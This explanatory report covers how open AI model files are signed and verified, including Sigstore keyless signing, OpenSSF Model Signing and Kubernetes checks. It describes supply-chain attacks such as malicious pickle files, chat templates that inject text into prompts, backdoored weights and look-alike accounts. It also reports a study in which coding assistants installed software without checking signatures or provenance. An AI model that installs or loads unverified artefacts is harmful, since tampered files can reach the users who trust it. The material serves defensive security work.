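# Provenance and signing for trained AI models: what a trusted marketplace could verify and what it could not

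## Model files, adapters and the questions a buyer would ask

An open model is a trained neural network whose files anyone may download, run and change. Most people get these files from a hub, a website where anyone may publish models. Hugging Face is the best known, and *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine learning files, lists Kaggle, ModelScope and the ONNX Model Zoo alongside it. Cloud and hardware companies also run catalogues, called cloud registries, for their own customers. A model's provenance is the history of its files: who trained it and on what data, who changed it afterwards, and who uploaded it. The publisher is the person or organisation under whose name the files appear, and may not have trained the model.

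Provenance matters because people who download a model have usually never dealt with its makers and cannot check its several billion numbers for mistakes. Software distributors have faced a similar problem for decades. Their main tool, the digital signature, also works fairly well for models, but it proves less than a buyer might expect.

### How many models, and how many hands

AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025) reports that Hugging Face took more than 1,000 days from March 2022 to reach its first million models and another 335 days to reach its second. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report on open source, gave 13 million users and over 2 million public models for 2025. TheCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* puts the number of public model repositories at 2.43 million in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August. TheCUBE Research does not name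 its source, but its figures for models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family match those that Constellation Research quotes from Hugging Face's August report, so the repository count very probably comes from that report too.

A small share of these models accounts for nearly all downloads. In the spring report, the 200 most downloaded models, or 0.01% of the total, took 49.6% of downloads, and about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each. TheCUBE Research's August figures give 1.5% of repositories 99.2% of downloads and put 85.6% of models below 200. The two sets of figures must use different counting rules, so they don't show a trend. The spring figures imply that about a million models had 200 downloads or more, and the August figures imply about 426,000, but a model's lifetime total cannot fall. Either way, a check that covered only the few hundred most popular models would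 protect about half of all downloads, while someone who picked a less popular model would have few earlier users to warn them of problems.

Many popular model files come from people who did not train the original model. Hugging Face reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's share of development fell from around 70% to 37%. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage large models for end users. It also reports that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

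### What a model artefact contains

A model artefact is the set of files a computer needs to run a trained model. Most of its size comes from the weights, the numbers that training adjusted, which the computer multiplies with the input at each layer. A configuration file gives the number of layers and the shape of each weight matrix. The tokenizer cuts text into pieces and assigns each piece a number, because the network can only process numbers. A chat template combines instructions, user messages and earlier replies into a single text in the format the model requires. Some artefacts also include Python code, usually because the standard libraries do not yet support the model's design.

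Weights and code create different dangers. Altered weights may lead a model to give the wrong dose of a drug, but they cannot open a file or send data unless someone has connected the model's output to a program that can. Python code in the artefact runs with all the rights of the user who loads it. The chat template falls between the two, because developers write it in a small language with loops and conditions, which the loading library normally runs in a restricted environment. Without escaping that environment, a hostile template can add a sentence to the prompt whenever a certain word appears, leaving the weights unchanged. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), which studies attacks of this kind, notes that publishers commonly sign only some of the files, such as the weights, and treat templates and configuration as freely editable.

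Even a file of weights can be dangerous to load if it uses the wrong format. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding objects in memory, and those instructions can call any function with any arguments during loading. Chainguard, a software security company, describes a scenario in which a data scientist loads downloaded weights in a notebook with a live connection to a production database, giving an attacker access to the database. Researchers have found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face. The newer safetensors format avoids the problem by holding only a table of names, shapes and positions followed by the raw numbers, with nothing to execute.

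### Adapters and quantised copies

Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, so many people train an adapter instead: a small file of extra weights that changes what the base model does. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds a correction to it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number, often 8 or 16, and α is a constant that scales the correction. Training normally starts with B at zero, so W' equals W, and then adjusts only A and B.

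An adapter is much smaller than the model it modifies. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16,777,216 numbers. With r = 16, A and B together hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, which is 1/128 as many. In a model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, an adapter that corrects four such matrices in each layer has 128 × 131,072 numbers, as many as one full matrix. At two bytes per number, the adapter occupies about 34 MB and the model 14 GB.

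Training fitted the product BA to one particular W, and the adapter is useless without it. Software will often add the correction to a different W of the same shape without raising an error, producing a model that nobody intended. Identifying the adapter file exactly therefore does not identify the model that will run. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary software signing is poorly suited to models, partly because deployed systems may combine models, adapters and prompt templates only at the moment of use.

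Quantisation shrinks the base model itself by storing its weights at lower precision. Four bits can represent only 16 values. In one simple scheme, a program takes a block of 32 weights, chooses a scale s for the block, and replaces each weight w with the whole number q nearest to w/s, between −8 and 7. At run time the computer uses s × q. If s is 0.02, a weight of 0.037 is stored as 2 and comes back as 0.04. Storing each scale in 16 bits brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight, so the 14 GB model now takes just under 4 GB. The quantised model usually behaves much like the original, but its file is almost entirely different.

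### A clinic downloads a model

Suppose a clinic wants to turn doctors' dictation into structured notes on its own machines, so that patient data stay in the building. It downloads a 4-bit copy of an open model and an adapter for medical notes. A company trained and released the base model. A volunteer, the quantiser, made the 4-bit copy. A university researcher trained the adapter using the original 16-bit weights. The hub stored and delivered the files. These four parties may never have been in contact with each other.

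This arrangement is ordinary. A listing on Hugging Face includes copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in GGUF, a common format for quantised models, from two accounts other than DeepSeek's, bartowski and lmstudio-community. The model's name also reflects an earlier step in the chain, since DeepSeek built it on Alibaba's Qwen.

If W₄ is the clinic's rounded copy of W, the clinic runs W₄ + (α/r)BA, a model nobody has published. The base publisher tested W, the researcher tested W + (α/r)BA, and the volunteer may have tried a few prompts on W₄. The clinic is the first to combine these pieces and, if it tests the result, could well be the first to do so.

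Bigger organisations may not be much better informed. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by Plexal, a British innovation company, and GCSCC, an Oxford University research centre, 78% of workshop participants had limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. The survey behind the workshop had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations, so the figure is at best a rough indication.

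### Digests, signatures, attestations and trusted hardware

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest. Changing one byte of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. A manifest lists every file in an artefact with its digest, so a page of text can identify many gigabytes of files. The manifest only helps if the clinic gets it from somewhere the attacker does not control, because someone who can replace a file on a download page can probably also replace the digest beside it.

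Signatures deal with that weakness. The publisher keeps a private key and shares the matching public key. A signing program uses the private key and the digest of the manifest to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key approved exactly these bytes, but not who that person is. Establishing their identity is much of the practical difficulty of signing. NVIDIA already signs the models in its catalogue, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), though operators who download them still have to set up signature checks by hand.

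An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact, such as how someone built or tested it. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists what a build attestation for ordinary software records: the builder's identity, the instructions and parameters, the environment variables, and the digests of all the inputs. The clinic's quantiser could similarly sign a statement naming the conversion program, its 4-bit setting and the digest of the base weights. A valid signature would not show that the statement is true, because the quantiser could sign a false one.

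A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces the need to rely on the quantiser's word. A TEE is hardware that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. It takes a digest of the program before running it, then signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs, using a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. The clinic would then be trusting the manufacturer and assuming that nobody has compromised the chip.

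### Five questions

With these tools in hand, the clinic can ask:

1. Are the bytes unaltered?
2. Who released them?
3. Which data, models and changes did they come from?
4. Is it safe to load them?
5. How will the model behave?

Answering one of these questions seldom answers the next. Suppose the 4-bit file matches the quantiser's signed manifest. The clinic then knows that nobody has altered the bytes since the quantiser signed them and, if it knows whose key it is, who released them. It does not know whether the quantiser started from the base publisher's weights, or which route the file took. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a publisher who uploads one signed file to two registries leaves identical signatures in both places. The route makes no difference to the bytes, but it matters if the clinic is relying on a particular hub to scan files or withdraw bad ones.

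Lineage, the chain of datasets, base models and transformations behind a model, is hard to establish even for models counted in bulk. In its spring report, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or over 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compares that claim with Hugging Face's own August figure of 151,448. Hugging Face counts only models on its own site, which may explain part of the gap, but its two spring counts differ even though both cover only that site.

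Safe loading is a separate matter from provenance and behaviour. A model with a fully documented lineage may still arrive as a pickle file, and a safetensors file that loads safely may contain a backdoor, meaning behaviour someone trained or inserted into the model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The clinic's model, for example, might leave allergies out of a note whenever the dictation mentions a certain drug. For ordinary behaviour, provenance mainly helps the clinic identify whose test results apply. The base publisher's results are for W, which is not the model the clinic is running.

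### Where an attacker can get in

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, argue that attackers have already exploited some of the weak points between training and download. They adapt their map of those points from SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, replacing the build with training and the package registry with the hub. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* defines integrity as protection against tampering or unauthorised modification at any stage of the software's life. The examples below apply the adapted map to the clinic.

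| Point of attack | What it could mean for the clinic |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised change to the source | An employee of the base publisher slips a few lines into the training code |
| Break-in at the source repository | An outsider does the same with a stolen account |
| Training from modified source | The training run uses code that differs from the version that colleagues reviewed |
| Compromised dependency | Someone has planted false medical text in a public dataset, or tampered with a library |
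| Compromised training process | An intruder on the training machines alters the weights during the run |
| Upload of a modified model | Someone with the quantiser's access token replaces the 4-bit file |
| Compromised hub | The hub delivers different bytes from those the quantiser uploaded |
| Use of a compromised model | The clinic picks an account whose name differs from the quantiser's by one letter |

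Meiklejohn and colleagues observe that research has extensively explored one of these rows, compromised training data, and they want to draw attention to the much wider attack surface around it. Two reported incidents support their point. Plexal and GCSCC report that in 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package named torchtriton, which imitated a component of the PyTorch machine learning library and stole data from users' machines. In 2024 the press reported that ByteDance had dismissed an intern for interfering with a training run.

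In the clinic's case, the same map applies at each stage. The quantiser and the adapter's author both depend on the base publisher's finished model, and each then runs their own process, which an attacker could enter. False text in the base model's training data may survive rounding to four bits and the addition of an adapter, and neither of the later parties would have a reason to look for it.

A signature can expose changes made after signing, such as a replaced upload or tampering by a dishonest hub. It does not help if the clinic has chosen the look-alike account, because that account's owner can sign files too. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore present signing as a first step that gives a basic kind of integrity. Attestations can also expose problems that arise before signing. In an example from SLSA, an attacker requests a build from a private, altered copy of the code. The build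 service records where the code came from, and the user's software rejects the result because the location is not the official one. Poisoned data would pass that test if the publisher had collected them in good faith from the usual place.

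## How a model is signed and how a signature is checked

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of open-source software, released version 1.0 of its format for signing models, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), in April 2025. NVIDIA and IBM sign models in this format, and Google's model hub, Kaggle, has tried it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes a standard for any type of model file and any size of model. OMS uses existing cryptography and specifies how one signature can cover a whole set of files and how to store the result so that other programs can read it.

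### From a folder of files to a signature

A publisher starts with the finished folder, which contains the weights, configuration, tokenizer, chat template and anything else a user will download. The signing program hashes every file and writes a manifest that lists each file's path and digest. If someone later swapped the names of two files, a check would fail because each file's digest would no longer match the one listed for its path.

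The program then wraps the manifest in further layers. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes them from the inside out:

| Layer | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | The path and digest of every file | Identifies the exact contents of the folder |
| in-toto statement | The manifest, in a standard form for claims about software | Lets existing security tools read the manifest |
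| DSSE envelope | The statement and the signature on it | Keeps the two together in one file |
| Sigstore bundle | The envelope, a public key or certificate, and any log entry | Gives the user's software the material for a check |

The finished bundle is a small separate file. The publisher puts it beside the model and leaves the model's own files as they were.

Red Hat also explains why one manifest suits models better than two older methods. If a publisher signed the model as a single packed file, someone who needed only the tokenizer would have to download and hash everything. If the publisher signed each file separately, every signature could be valid even if the files came from different releases, such as this month's weights and last year's chat template. With a manifest, correcting one line of a configuration file still requires a new signature, but the digests of the large weight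 files stay the same.

The format can also hold annotations, such as a model's training data or hardware. Maruseac and colleagues list these as a future addition, so at launch the clinic could use OMS mainly to answer its first two questions, whether the bytes are unaltered and who released them.

### Signing without a long-lived key

OMS works with several kinds of key. A publisher can generate a key pair, keep the private key for years and give out the public one. A company can also use certificates from its own certificate authority or a commercial one. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. Both methods suit organisations with security staff. The volunteer who made the clinic's 4-bit copy would have to protect a private key at home and get the public key to every stranger who might download the file.

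Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, offers a way round this that its developers call keyless signing. The name is slightly misleading, because there is a key, but the program uses it once and throws it away. For the quantiser, signing would go like this:

1. The signing program opens a login page at an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub. The quantiser logs in, and the provider issues a token confirming that this person controls the account.
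2. The program creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.
4. The program signs the statement with the private key and discards the key.
5. The program records the signature and the certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, and receives proof of the entry and its time.
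6. The program saves everything in the bundle.

The log entry is necessary because the certificate expires quickly. A clinic that checks the model six months later needs evidence that the model was signed while the certificate was still valid, and the time recorded in the log provides that evidence.

A transparency log is a public record to which its operator can add entries but from which nobody can quietly remove them. The usual construction is a tree of hashes, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Each entry has its own hash at the bottom of the tree, and each value higher up is the hash of the two values below it:

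parent = H(left child, right child)

Changing any entry changes the single value at the top. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring value at each level, and anyone can recompute the path to the top. In a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. The clinic can therefore check one entry without downloading the log.

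The identity in the certificate can belong to a person or to a company's automated release process. An automated process's identity is tied to a particular script and version. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends keyless signing as the default for every machine learning pipeline, and suggests that training frameworks could sign a model automatically whenever a developer saves it.

### How the clinic checks a signature

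Before it runs anything, the clinic has to decide whose signature it expects and which identity provider should have confirmed that identity. It gives both to the checking program, along with the model and the bundle. The program then:

1. confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate, and that the certificate contains the expected identity and provider;
2. confirms that the log holds the signing event and that it took place while the certificate was valid;
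3. uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature on the statement;
4. hashes the downloaded files and compares their paths and digests with the manifest.

If the publisher signed with a long-lived key, the clinic supplies the public key or a certificate it already trusts, and the program has no identity login or log entry to check.

The check needs an expected identity because anyone can sign any model. In Red Hat's demonstration, the user downloads one of IBM's Granite models from Hugging Face, signs it with their own login, checks the signature against that login and sees the message "Verification succeeded". The result is correct, but it does not show that IBM released the files. If the clinic read the signer's name from the bundle and checked for that name, an attacker could replace the model and the bundle together and pass every step.

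IBM tells users to check its signatures for an IBM email address set up for Granite and for IBM's own login service. Both must match, because a different login service might let a stranger register under the same address.

A large company can publish its signing identity on its website and in its documentation. The volunteer quantiser may have only a profile on the hub that hosts the file. The clinic then learns from the signature only that the same account signed this month's file and last month's, which is still useful if last month's file worked well.

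### What a valid signature covers

Once the clinic has the right identity, the file comparison is strict. When Red Hat deleted the configuration file from the signed folder, the check failed. It would also fail if someone changed a single byte of the weights or added a file whose path is not in the manifest. This strictness can cause false alarms. IBM warns users to make sure their download tool has fetched the real weight files, because the version-control software on model hubs first delivers small placeholders that do not match the signed digests.

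The signature does not protect files left out of the manifest. IBM's command skips two items that version-control software creates, which is reasonable because neither affects how the model runs. But a careless publisher could use the same option to leave out a chat template.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, published in August 2026, tested changes to files that a model's signature can leave out. The researchers left the weights alone and changed only the wrapper (the templates and scripts that prepare the prompt and format the reply) and a settings file that the wrapper reads. The changes were harmless, such as an added banner. On the five main models, the altered behaviour appeared in 91% to 100% of cases with no defence, and in 75% to 82% when signatures covered the weights but not the wrapper and settings.

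It is hard to attribute the fall to the signatures, because the attack never touched a signed file. The paper attributes rates below 100% to differences in how programs display, parse and filter the output. It argues that signing the full set of files would block the attack, because the altered wrapper would no longer match the manifest. This holds when an outsider changes the wrapper after the official release, but a hostile publisher would sign the hostile wrapper along with the other files.

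The same limit applies to weights. If someone plants a backdoor before the publisher signs, the manifest will list the digests of the backdoored files, and the check will succeed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a quantiser's signature shows who made the copy but not that the copy is faithful to the original model.

No publisher's signature covers the clinic's combination of 4-bit weights and adapter, but the clinic can sign the combination itself with existing tools. It can verify each part, put both in one folder, test them together and sign the folder. Its machines would then accept only the pair it tested.

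### Is a published digest enough?

Publishing a digest is simpler than signing a model. A digest can be enough for a single download if the clinic copies it from somewhere other than the hub, such as the base publisher's own website.

A clinic that relies on digests must obtain a new one through a safe channel for every release. With signatures, it needs to learn the publisher's identity only once. After that, the bundle can sit beside the files on an untrusted hub, because an attacker cannot forge a new bundle.

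This advantage disappears if the clinic obtains the publisher's key from the attacker. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download NVIDIA's certificate from the service that runs its model catalogue. If the clinic did so before every check, an intruder who controlled that service could replace the certificate, the signature and the model together. The clinic would be safer if it downloaded the certificate once, compared it with a copy from another source and kept it for later checks.

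Digests protect better against substituted models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* points out that every model a publisher has ever signed still passes a check of the signer alone. An attacker who controls the storage could therefore deliver an old version with a known fault, which security engineers call a rollback attack, or a different model from the same publisher. A user who insists on one particular digest would reject both. The paper proposes offering both methods, with a signature policy that also names the expected model and, where possible, its version. The clinic could sensibly check the signature when it chooses a release, record the digest of the manifest, and accept only that digest until it decides to upgrade.

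### The cost of hashing a large model

Signing and checking both require a computer to read and hash the entire model. This takes much longer than producing the signature itself, which took about 9 milliseconds on a graphics processor (GPU) in *Sentry*. In the same study, an ordinary processor (CPU) took up to 26 seconds to hash a model of 1.6 billion parameters (8.6 GB). At that speed, the clinic's 4 GB file would take about 12 seconds and a 100 GB model about five minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* also gives several minutes for 100 GB.

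When the hashing happens can matter more than how fast it is. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* compared hashing a model while it downloads with hashing it afterwards:

| Size of model | Download only | Hash during download | Hash after download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s | 203.6 s |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1%. A separate pass added 7% for the smaller model and 53%, or nearly 20 minutes, for the larger one. The test machine had 32 GB of memory, so the smaller model was still in memory when the second pass began, while the larger one had to be read from the disk again. Reading 140 GB in those extra 1,186 seconds means a rate of 118 MB per second, close to the disk's limit. The computer was therefore mostly waiting for data, and a faster hash function would hardly have helped.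 The test measured only the hashing, not the rest of the signature check, which in keyless mode can involve contacting Sigstore's servers.

Most users will check a model once, after downloading it, and can easily spare the time. An organisation that wants to check a model every time it loads may need a faster method. The standard way of computing SHA-256 works through a file from beginning to end, with each step depending on the one before, so a GPU can't divide the work among its thousands of small processors. *Sentry* uses the same kind of hash tree as a transparency log. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel, and then combines the results in pairs until one digest remains.

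Its best design, which hashes the weights in place in GPU memory, was between 11 and 269 times faster than the CPU. The highest figure is for SHA-3, which is slow on CPUs. Modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, and with that function the same GPU was at most about 30 times faster. The method needed only 54 MB of extra memory for the 8.6 GB model, and four types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical digests.

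Sentry runs only on NVIDIA hardware, and its largest test model was small by current standards. The digest from a hash tree differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same data, so the publisher and the user have to agree on the method. Sentry's model check hashes the weights in GPU memory, so a user would have to check the chat template and other text files separately.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from Intel Labs, gives another reason to hash on the GPU. If the CPU checks the weights and then sends them to the GPU, an intruder on the machine may be able to change them in between. The paper proposes a design for GPUs from several manufacturers, but its hardware-signed proof that the check took place depends on an Intel technology that was not yet available. Its claim that the method takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte calls for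 some caution, because just reading a gigabyte takes a millisecond at 1 TB per second, the low end of the GPU memory speeds the paper gives.

### Which models have signatures?

NVIDIA has the clearest record of adoption. It reports that since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it claims to be the first major hub to do so. Signed models carry a badge on their web pages. One of NVIDIA's own examples is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them, so this signature shows that NVIDIA released that copy, but not that Meta approved the same bytes.

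IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that later versions may break compatibility. It offers the signatures mainly to "security-conscious users".

Google and OpenSSF tried to remove the work of signing for Kaggle uploaders. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which people uploaded models in the usual way and the hub signed them automatically with the uploader's Kaggle identity. The hub then checked the signature itself and displayed the result. This spares uploaders from learning new tools, but it makes the signature only as reliable as the hub and the uploader's account, and it leaves open who should hold the power to sign. It is unclear whether ordinary users ever got the feature. The case study reports integrating OMS into Kaggle, but it calls the work a prototype and an experiment, and it mentions neither a public launch nor a number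 of signed models.

Hugging Face stores each model in a repository and records every change as a commit, which the person making the change can sign. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Only two verified organisations had any such repositories. There seems to be no comparable count for the millions of repositories now on the site. Commit signatures are also different from OMS signatures, so the 2023 count does not measure how many publishers have since added OMS bundles.

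Outsiders also had trouble checking the few signatures that existed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not show users' public keys. The researchers found few of the keys on public key servers, so they relied on Hugging Face's own display of which signatures were valid. A user who did the same would be trusting Hugging Face, and one purpose of a signature is to make that trust unnecessary.

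Programmers in general sign little of their work by hand. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 869,437 commits on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and found that a third were correctly signed. However, GitHub automatically signs changes that people make through its website. Excluding these and commits by bots, only 9.65% of the remaining 399,520 commits were correctly signed. About 87% of the correctly signed commits therefore came from the website or from bots. This result cannot be compared directly with the Hugging Face figure, which counts repositories, but it suggests that automatic signing, as in the Kaggle prototype, would increase adoption more than asking each publisher to sign.

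### Who checks the signatures?

A signature has no effect unless somebody checks it, and the tools described so far leave that to the user. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on meant to make the check automatic in Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across a group of machines. Kubernetes starts programs in units called pods. The add-on, called the model validation operator, inserts a signature check before a pod starts, and the pod does not run if the check fails.

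The add-on checks only pods that an administrator has given a particular label. Other pods start without a check, and adding the label later has no effect until someone recreates the pod. The administrator must also supply the exact identity and provider used to sign the model. Sigstore described the software as alpha, an early version still under heavy development.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, from July 2026, examines why checks that already exist for other software are not applied to models. Kubernetes administrators can require a valid signature on a container image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs, before a pod starts. But KServe, a popular system for running models on Kubernetes, usually downloads the weights from separate storage after Kubernetes has approved the pod, so the check cannot cover them. Publishers can avoid the problem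 by packing the model as a container image too, although current tools need special configuration to check images that hold only a model.

For models in ordinary storage, the paper's author has proposed adding the check to the part of KServe that downloads them. Under this design, a missing signature must stop the pod just as a bad one does, because an attacker who can replace a model can also delete the signature bundle beside it. The pod must also stop if the checking program crashes or cannot reach a service it needs. Administrators could choose a milder setting that only warns while they prepare their older models, but according to the paper, this setting protects nothing.

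Even under the strict setting, the check runs only once, so another program in the same pod might change the files afterwards. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal when the paper appeared.

AI systems increasingly install software themselves. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) tested whether coding assistants look at evidence of where software comes from. Shan took six real research projects, three from supercomputing and three from quantum computing, and made several copies of each, adding a signed release, a build attestation, a list of components, a statement of the project's official channels, or all four. Some copies carried signatures or attestations from the wrong signer. Shan then asked assistants to install the software and recorded which files they opened and which commands they ran.

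In 2,114 completed trials, assistants opened any of this evidence 16 times, six of them after running the installation. They never ran a verification command, so a signature from the wrong person made no more difference than a valid one. Requiring approval before each command did not help either, but a script granted every request, so the study does not show what a careful human would have done.

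More than half the trials used a small model running on a local computer, which pulls the overall rate down. That model opened no evidence in 1,200 attempts and typically finished in two steps. Claude Sonnet 5 opened evidence in 13 of its 360 trials (3.6%). More capable models did no better in a smaller test. GPT-5.6 opened no evidence in 72 trials, and Claude Fable 5 opened none in 50.

The study covered research software, so assistants might behave differently when downloading model weights. The test machines had no internet access, and most installations failed because other required packages were missing. The assistants could still have opened the files offline, but they hardly ever did. Shan concludes that the program running the assistant should do the verification, which is also how the Kubernetes tools work.

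### Stolen keys and withdrawn models

If a thief copies a private key that a publisher has used for years, the thief can sign any file, and everyone who trusts the matching public key will accept it. The publisher has to revoke the key, which means telling users to stop trusting it. Software that doesn't check for revocations will keep accepting the thief's files. A clinic that keeps the public key on an offline machine could go on accepting them for a long time.

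Revoking a key also casts doubt on its older signatures. Suppose the key was stolen on 3 May and the publisher noticed on 10 May. The models the publisher signed in April are still good, but a plain signature carries no date that users can rely on, and the thief can put an April date on anything. Without an independent record of when each signature was made, cautious users would have to reject everything the key ever signed, and the publisher would have to sign its whole catalogue again with a new key. If a transparency log recorded each signing, users could accept the signatures from before 3 May and reject the rest, provided the publisher can work out when the theft happened, which is often difficult.

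Keyless signing leaves no long-lived key to steal, so an attacker would target the login instead. Someone who takes over the quantiser's Google account can obtain a genuine certificate in the quantiser's name and sign a harmful model with it. The certificate soon expires, but the signature remains valid because Sigstore is designed to let users check a model at any later time. Once the quantiser recovers the account, the attacker can't make new signatures, but the existing ones will still pass verification.

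The log makes such misuse easier to discover. Sigstore gives the example of a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name. Signing the model leaves a public entry that the insider cannot erase, but to catch it the publisher must monitor the log for its own identity and compare the entries with a list of its real releases. A company with a security team can do that, but a volunteer probably won't. In either case, users may have downloaded the model before anyone notices.

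A publisher may also need to withdraw a model when nobody has stolen anything, for example after discovering poisoned training data. The signature will still pass because the bytes and the signer have not changed. The launch announcements from Maruseac and colleagues and from Sigstore describe no way to withdraw a signature, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* lists protection against outdated versions as an open question.

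The Update Framework, a widely used design for software updates, partly solves this problem. The publisher regularly signs a short list of current versions that soon expires. A user who receives an expired list knows that something is wrong, and a user with an unexpired one can see that a withdrawn version is missing. A clinic without such a service would have to follow each publisher's announcements and keep its own list of digests to refuse.

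## Publisher names, badges and reputation

A signature check needs the name of the expected signer, and most users take that name from a page on a hub. On Hugging Face, a model's full name has the form Author/ModelName, where Author is the account name of a person or organisation. No two accounts can hold the same name at once. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, explain that developers write the full name into their programs, and Hugging Face's software fetches whatever files the name currently points to.

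Hugging Face does not reserve a name for the company known by it. In *Organization Verification*, a discussion on its forum, a user complained that strangers had registered the name of the user's organisation and were using its logos. A staff member, who took the organisation to be Jina AI, replied that anyone can create an organisation under any name. The company could open a second account and request a verified badge, request a transfer of the existing account, or send a legal complaint.

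### What a badge proves

According to the same member of staff, Hugging Face checks organisations by hand, and the badge means that an organisation is who it claims to be. Hugging Face's more recent documentation, *Advanced Security*, links the badge to domain verification, which is available to organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans. Sites usually verify a domain by asking the applicant to add a code to its public records, which only someone who controls the domain can do. GitHub's *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization* describes a similar badge. GitHub's older page, *About domain verification*, adds that the website and email address on the profile must match the verified domain.

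| What the user sees | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | Someone holds this name today | Who that is, and who held the name before |
| "Company" label | Apparently only how the account describes itself | Whether the company exists |
| Verified domain | The organisation controls a web address | Whether the address belongs to the company the user has in mind |
| Verified badge | Hugging Face accepts the organisation's claim about who it is | Whether its models are safe or work well |

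The "company" label on Hugging Face is easy to mistake for a sign that an organisation has been checked. One page has the label but no verified badge, and the organisation's name is "Test". The badge has nothing to do with models, and a company called Definely has a verified page with no public models. Evaluation Cards' *Get a verified checkmark* offers a comparable mark for test results. The mark shows that the results came from the organisation's own account, but they could still be wrong.

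Trust in a verified organisation also depends on who can join it. Hugging Face's *Managing organizations* explains that once an organisation sets a domain name, any user with a matching email address can join. Someone who took over an employee's mailbox might therefore become a member, unless the organisation uses the paid setting that requires administrators to approve new members. The damage would depend on the new member's role, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* warned in 2023 that organisation accounts gave members more rights than they needed.

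That study found a verified badge on 199 of 6,243 organisations, or 3.19%. Users could infer almost nothing from a missing badge, because nearly all honest organisations lacked one too. Users can also fail to notice that a badge is missing. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI Supply Chain Attacks on Hugging Face* points out that a program downloading a model by name could not check whether the organisation was verified.

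Protect AI, a security company, found accounts imitating Facebook, Visa, SpaceX and several other companies. Some of these accounts hosted malicious code. One, called facebook-llama, imitated Meta's real account, meta-llama. The fake account's model ran extra code if the user turned on a setting that lets Python files from the repository run. Another account used the name of Alshaya, a retail group. Its model file collected the user's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords for online services, and sent them to the attacker.

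### Names that look right

Software registries have long had trouble with typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a slight misspelling of a popular name and waits for users to download it by mistake. According to research cited in *TypoSmart* (2025), a single such package can attract hundreds of downloads. Detection tools usually look for names that differ from a popular one by a character or two.

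Such tools work less well on models. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) found that publishers normally use small changes to a name to label their models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are both genuine, and their names differ only in the model's size. A tool that flagged every near match would raise constant false alarms, and the paper warns that conventional tools will miss attacks that exploit these naming habits. The clinic would do better to compare the account name, which should stay the same from one release to the next.

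### Names that change hands

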